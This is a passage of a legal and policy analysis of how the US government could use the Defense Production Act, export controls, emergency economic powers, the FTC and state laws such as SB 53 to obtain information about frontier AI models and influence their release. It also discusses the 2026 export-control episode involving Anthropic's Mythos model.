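| Developer | Information | Testing | Supply | Limits on release |
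|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to the Pentagon | Yes, by contract or section 705 | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes, by contract; Title I can speed it up | By contract, if the developer agrees; doubtful under Title I |
| US firm that refuses federal work | Yes, under section 705 | Partly, by ordering the product under Title I | Probably, under Title I, for products it already sells | Doubtful, under Title I |
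| US firm that releases open weights | Yes, under section 705 | Doubtful before release; needs no special power afterward | Doubtful before release; needs no special power afterward | Doubtful before release; impossible afterward |
| Foreign firm with US customers | Partly, under section 705, through its US offices | Only as an ordinary customer | Only through a company in the United States that can provide the model | No |

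#### The Pentagon supplier

The Pentagon can get most of what it wants from a willing company through a contract. But the contract usually covers the model the company delivers. Under section 705, officials could also ask about a stronger model the company is still training and has not offered. Title I would give the Pentagon priority over other customers and perhaps a way around the company's restrictions on use.

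A contract can limit a model's release only if the developer agrees to the limit. The Pentagon could, for instance, offer to pay for three months of exclusive use before a public launch. The payment would have to cover the sales lost during that time and the customers who went to a competitor, and the developer could still refuse.

#### The American firm that refuses federal work

The Defense Production Act makes the most difference for a developer that refuses government contracts, because it has no contractual obligations to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require the developer to describe the models it is training, its defenses against theft and the results of its safety tests, although the developer could challenge some of the safety questions in court.

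Section 705 gives officials no clear right to run the model themselves, but Title I might let them. An agency could place a rated order for ordinary online access and have its staff test the model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks. The agency would have to connect the order to the national defense, for example to protecting power plants from AI-assisted hacking.

Such tests would reveal less than the voluntary ones run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agency would get the version on sale, with its safeguards in place, whereas developers often give CAISI a version without them. The company could refuse to supply an unreleased model on the ground that it does not sell one. Testers would also want to try to defeat the safeguards, which the company's terms of use might forbid.

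#### The American firm that releases open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, government staff can download the model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The only obstacle is the license. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, barred military use until the company made an exception for US agencies in November 2024.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open model after its release, so the government has to learn of any danger beforehand. Section 705 is more valuable to the government with open-model developers than with any other American developers, because the 2026 voluntary framework leaves open models out. A one-time survey could easily miss a model that a company had not yet planned. The quarterly notices that BIS proposed in 2024, covering the next six months, would suit open models better.

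#### The foreign firm with American customers

Section 705 applies to "any person", and a federal court can enforce a subpoena in any district where the recipient does business. A foreign developer with an office in California would therefore have to hand over records that the office controls. Records at its headquarters abroad are much harder to get, because an American judge can punish contempt only through people and assets within the court's reach. A Chinese company might also break Chinese law by complying, since China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China.

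Officials could learn more from the developer's American suppliers. BIS could ask a US cloud company which foreign customers rent its largest clusters. President Biden planned a standing requirement to report similar information, which the White House tied to the national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. But neither method would reach a developer that trains on its own machines in another country.

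The government also cannot enforce a rated order under Title I against a company in Paris or Beijing, although the Pentagon has arrangements under which some allied governments encourage their firms to put American defense orders first. The government could place an order with an American cloud company that hosts a foreign developer's open model, but it could already download that model without an order.

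### Learning of a danger and acting on it

Suppose BIS surveys a developer that refuses federal work, and the developer reports that its next model, which it plans to release in six weeks, helped untrained volunteers plan how to make a dangerous virus. Officials can warn health agencies, use Title III to pay for vaccines or diagnostic tests, and ask the company to delay the release. If it refuses, section 705 gives them no way to stop the release.

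In their 2024 survey of existing federal powers, Bullock and colleagues define full oversight of AI as tracking and licensing both the hardware and the creation of frontier models, and licensing the models' spread. The survey ranks eleven groups of laws by usefulness and puts the Defense Production Act first, but its short answer to whether the government could build such a system from existing laws is "no".

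Section 705 helps with tracking. For licensing, Bullock and colleagues suggest two possible uses of Title I, though they consider both unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive. The president could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety requirements written by BIS, or order companies that do not meet those requirements to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models.

Allocating chips fits the statute better than allocating access to a trained model, because chips can run short. But the president would probably need to make the findings the Act requires about scarcity and civilian hardship, since he would be controlling the distribution of a material across the market. Allocation would also work slowly, because a company denied new chips would have trouble training its next model but could still release one it had already finished.

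The government could delay a launch by ordering a company to do other work, but it would have to pay for that work. Filling a cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million if the government paid $2 an hour for each chip. A judge would also want to know which defense program needed all that computing. If none did, the company could argue that the president was using a power over priorities to impose a ban.

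In June 2026, the government had to act on a known danger, and it did not use the Defense Production Act. A company told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model; no reporting duty had alerted them. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials then tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. The Commerce Department stopped the release with export controls, which it imposed under a different statute.

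Knowing about a danger early can still help a government that cannot stop it. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. If agencies had received a report several months ahead, they could have started that work before the model was ready. But they would also have needed to warn the people who run vulnerable systems, and section 705 restricts what officials can disclose outside the government.

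### Other compulsory powers

#### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares them with a foreign national inside the United States. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can immediately impose this requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without writing a new regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2022 letter that stopped Nvidia from shipping certain chips to China and Russia without a license.

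The letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 went much further. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners on short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

So the effect on American users depended partly on how Anthropic ran its service. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans, and a similar letter would not have stopped a purely domestic release.

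Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted 18 days. When it granted the exemptions, Commerce noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government therefore also gained some influence over later models.

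The legal basis for the export controls directive to Anthropic is doubtful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely, without transferring the software itself, is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with only private, one-off directives.

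Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets for controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Sam Liccardo's office also asked whether open models still available to download had the same dangerous ability. If they did, restricting Anthropic's models would have achieved little. Export controls are a poor remedy for that problem because they generally don't cover software published without restrictions. Commerce might try to act before a developer uploads the weights, but it would then have to defend a new reading of the rules.

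#### Emergency economic powers

During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve a foreign interest. It is the strongest of these laws against a foreign developer with American customers. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

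A foreign AI company could challenge such a ban under an exception that Congress wrote for informational materials and personal communications. Federal courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A chatbot's answers or published model weights might also qualify.

The Defense Production Act gives the government little power over an American developer that releases a model domestically. Lawfare considered and dismissed both it and the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis for mandatory vetting of new models. Bullock and colleagues note that the 1934 law might let a president shut down servers in a national emergency, but they consider that use unlikely.

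#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company works for the government. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, topics that overlap with what BIS asked about in 2024.

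The FTC can do more than BIS with what it learns. If it finds that a company misled customers about safety, it can seek an order controlling the company's conduct, and these orders often last 20 years. But it must first find a violation of consumer law, and a developer that accurately describes a dangerous model and sells it to willing customers may not have deceived anyone. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might help the government track AI development but was unlikely to become a licensing agency.

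#### State laws and federal bills

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundred times the fine under section 705.

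SB 53 applies to both open and closed models, and it does not depend on a contract, a president's policy or a connection to national defense. Much of what developers write under it is public, while BIS keeps survey answers secret. But a published report is likely to leave out security details that a company would give BIS in confidence. SB 53 also does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

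New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which was due to take effect at the start of 2027. Congress could override some of these duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan proposal that would regulate AI and displace some state laws. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

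### Could developers cooperate under section 708?

Section 708 of the Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense. A company sued under antitrust law for carrying out an approved agreement can use the approval as a defense. Unlike the compulsory powers, section 708 stays in force when the rest of the Act lapses.

President Trump invoked it for munitions in a memorandum of June 11, 2026. Weapons makers share many suppliers and bottlenecks, but they risk breaking antitrust law if they plan production together. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said the agreements would let them "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He had been pushing for them for nine months.

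The government has also used section 708 for nuclear fuel. The Energy Department began by publishing procedures for such agreements in the Federal Register in 2025. The Justice Department (2026) describes the antitrust defense as limited and plans to monitor the companies together with the Energy Department and the FTC.

#### What AI companies might agree on

Bullock and colleagues suggest that section 708 could cover joint safety research, common safety standards, sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and even agreements to pause development or limit how quickly training runs grow. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even when the benefits are clear.

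That fear is more realistic for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing. Sharing data on attempts to misuse models has obvious benefits and little effect on prices. Lawfare points out that a pause is one of the hard cases because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

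In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An approved agreement would have given the companies a defense for what they did under it, but probably not for what they said or did beforehand.

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the public debate suggests. Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A Just Security article gives a less confident assessment of the existing options, since an FTC advisory opinion or a Justice Department business review often takes months.

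Section 708 would not necessarily be faster. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or preparedness. The attorney general must then find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or no agreement at all, according to a Federal Register notice (2026).

Sharing information about hacking abilities could pass both tests, because AI-assisted attacks threaten critical infrastructure and no single developer sees all of them. A pause would be harder to approve, because the munitions and nuclear agreements are meant to increase supply and a pause would reduce it. Supporters of a pause could answer that a company cannot slow down alone without losing to its competitors, so no weaker agreement would be enough. The attorney general would still have to accept that slower development helps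 national defense even though China might not slow down.

The Trump administration seems unlikely to accept it. When AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

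Members of Congress have proposed narrower protection. At one point in 2026, senators had secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An amendment that Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee in June would protect exchanges of information about AI unless the attorney general or the FTC found that the companies were acting in bad faith. Both the amendment and the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) borrow definitions from a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The sponsors probably have security threats in mind rather than a slowdown.

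A section 708 agreement has the same weakness as a contract, because it binds only the companies that join. A developer that refuses government work might still accept such an agreement more readily than a contract, because it would be making promises to its peers about safety and would not have to supply its model to the military.

### Is the Act a good fallback?

#### The case for it

A developer cannot escape section 705 by refusing to cooperate. A company under compulsion may still tell officials as little as it can, reading each question narrowly and volunteering nothing, while a willing company might give CAISI the model itself. But knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and even a grudging answer about a cluster's location and size would be useful.

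The Act is also available now. Bullock and colleagues warned in July 2024 that new legislation might be months or years away, and Congress still had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Relying on the Act could add to the delay, because lawmakers feel less pressure to write clear duties if a president can improvise them. This is a serious objection to using Title I as a licensing system, but a weaker one to using it for a survey, which would give Congress better information for writing a law.

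Baker would also reserve allocation, the most drastic power, for a crisis. In the preamble to his study, published by Georgetown University's CSET, he suggests that it might be appropriate in wartime or if another country made an AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive advantage. He wanted officials to debate the Act before they needed it, so that they would discover its gaps in time.

Supporters can also argue that the government may not have to use the Act if developers cooperate to avoid an order. The record is mixed. The Pentagon's threat did not change Anthropic's position. But after the June export controls, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026).

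A threat is more convincing when companies have seen the government carry it out. BIS routinely runs compulsory surveys, so a developer would have good reason to believe a threat to send one. No president has used Title I to rewrite an AI developer's terms, so a developer might risk assuming that none will.

Threats are a problem in themselves, because a company that yields to one leaves no order for a judge to review. Representative Sam Liccardo responded to the Anthropic dispute with a plan to amend the Act to bar agencies from retaliating against AI companies, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

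#### The case against it

The $10,000 fine will not deter a company worth billions, although the risk of prison or contempt might. At least some companies answered in 2024, but they were already willing to share similar information. A developer that objects in principle could make the government go to court and might release its model before the judge ruled.

Even a complete answer does not let officials stop a release, but the reports can help them decide when to apply a stronger law. In June 2026, officials acted on another company's warning about a weakness that Anthropic considered minor and common to other models. Test results from several developers would have helped them judge whether Anthropic was right. The reports would be less useful if the government had no lawful power to act on them, and the legal basis for the export controls is uncertain.

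Any president can also stop the reports, as Trump did on his first day. Contract clauses and voluntary frameworks are no safer from a new president. A later president could restart reporting quickly, as BIS sent its 2024 survey 88 days after Biden signed his order. The harm is that the government loses track of who is training what in the years between. State laws are steadier because a president cannot revoke them by executive order.

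The most difficult objection is that compulsion may discourage voluntary cooperation. A company that expects officials to demand its test results might run fewer tests or write less down. Biden's order increased this risk because its interim wording did not clearly require any tests.

Events in 2024 suggest that a limited demand for information need not do much damage. That August, seven months after BIS sent its compulsory survey, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let government staff test their models. But an order to supply a model for a use its developer rejects would give the company a reason to keep its best work away from the government.

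Officials could reduce the risk by sending the same survey to every large developer, including those that already cooperate. If they surveyed only companies that had declined a voluntary review, those companies would see it as punishment. A developer that had also criticized the government could then claim retaliation, as Anthropic did.
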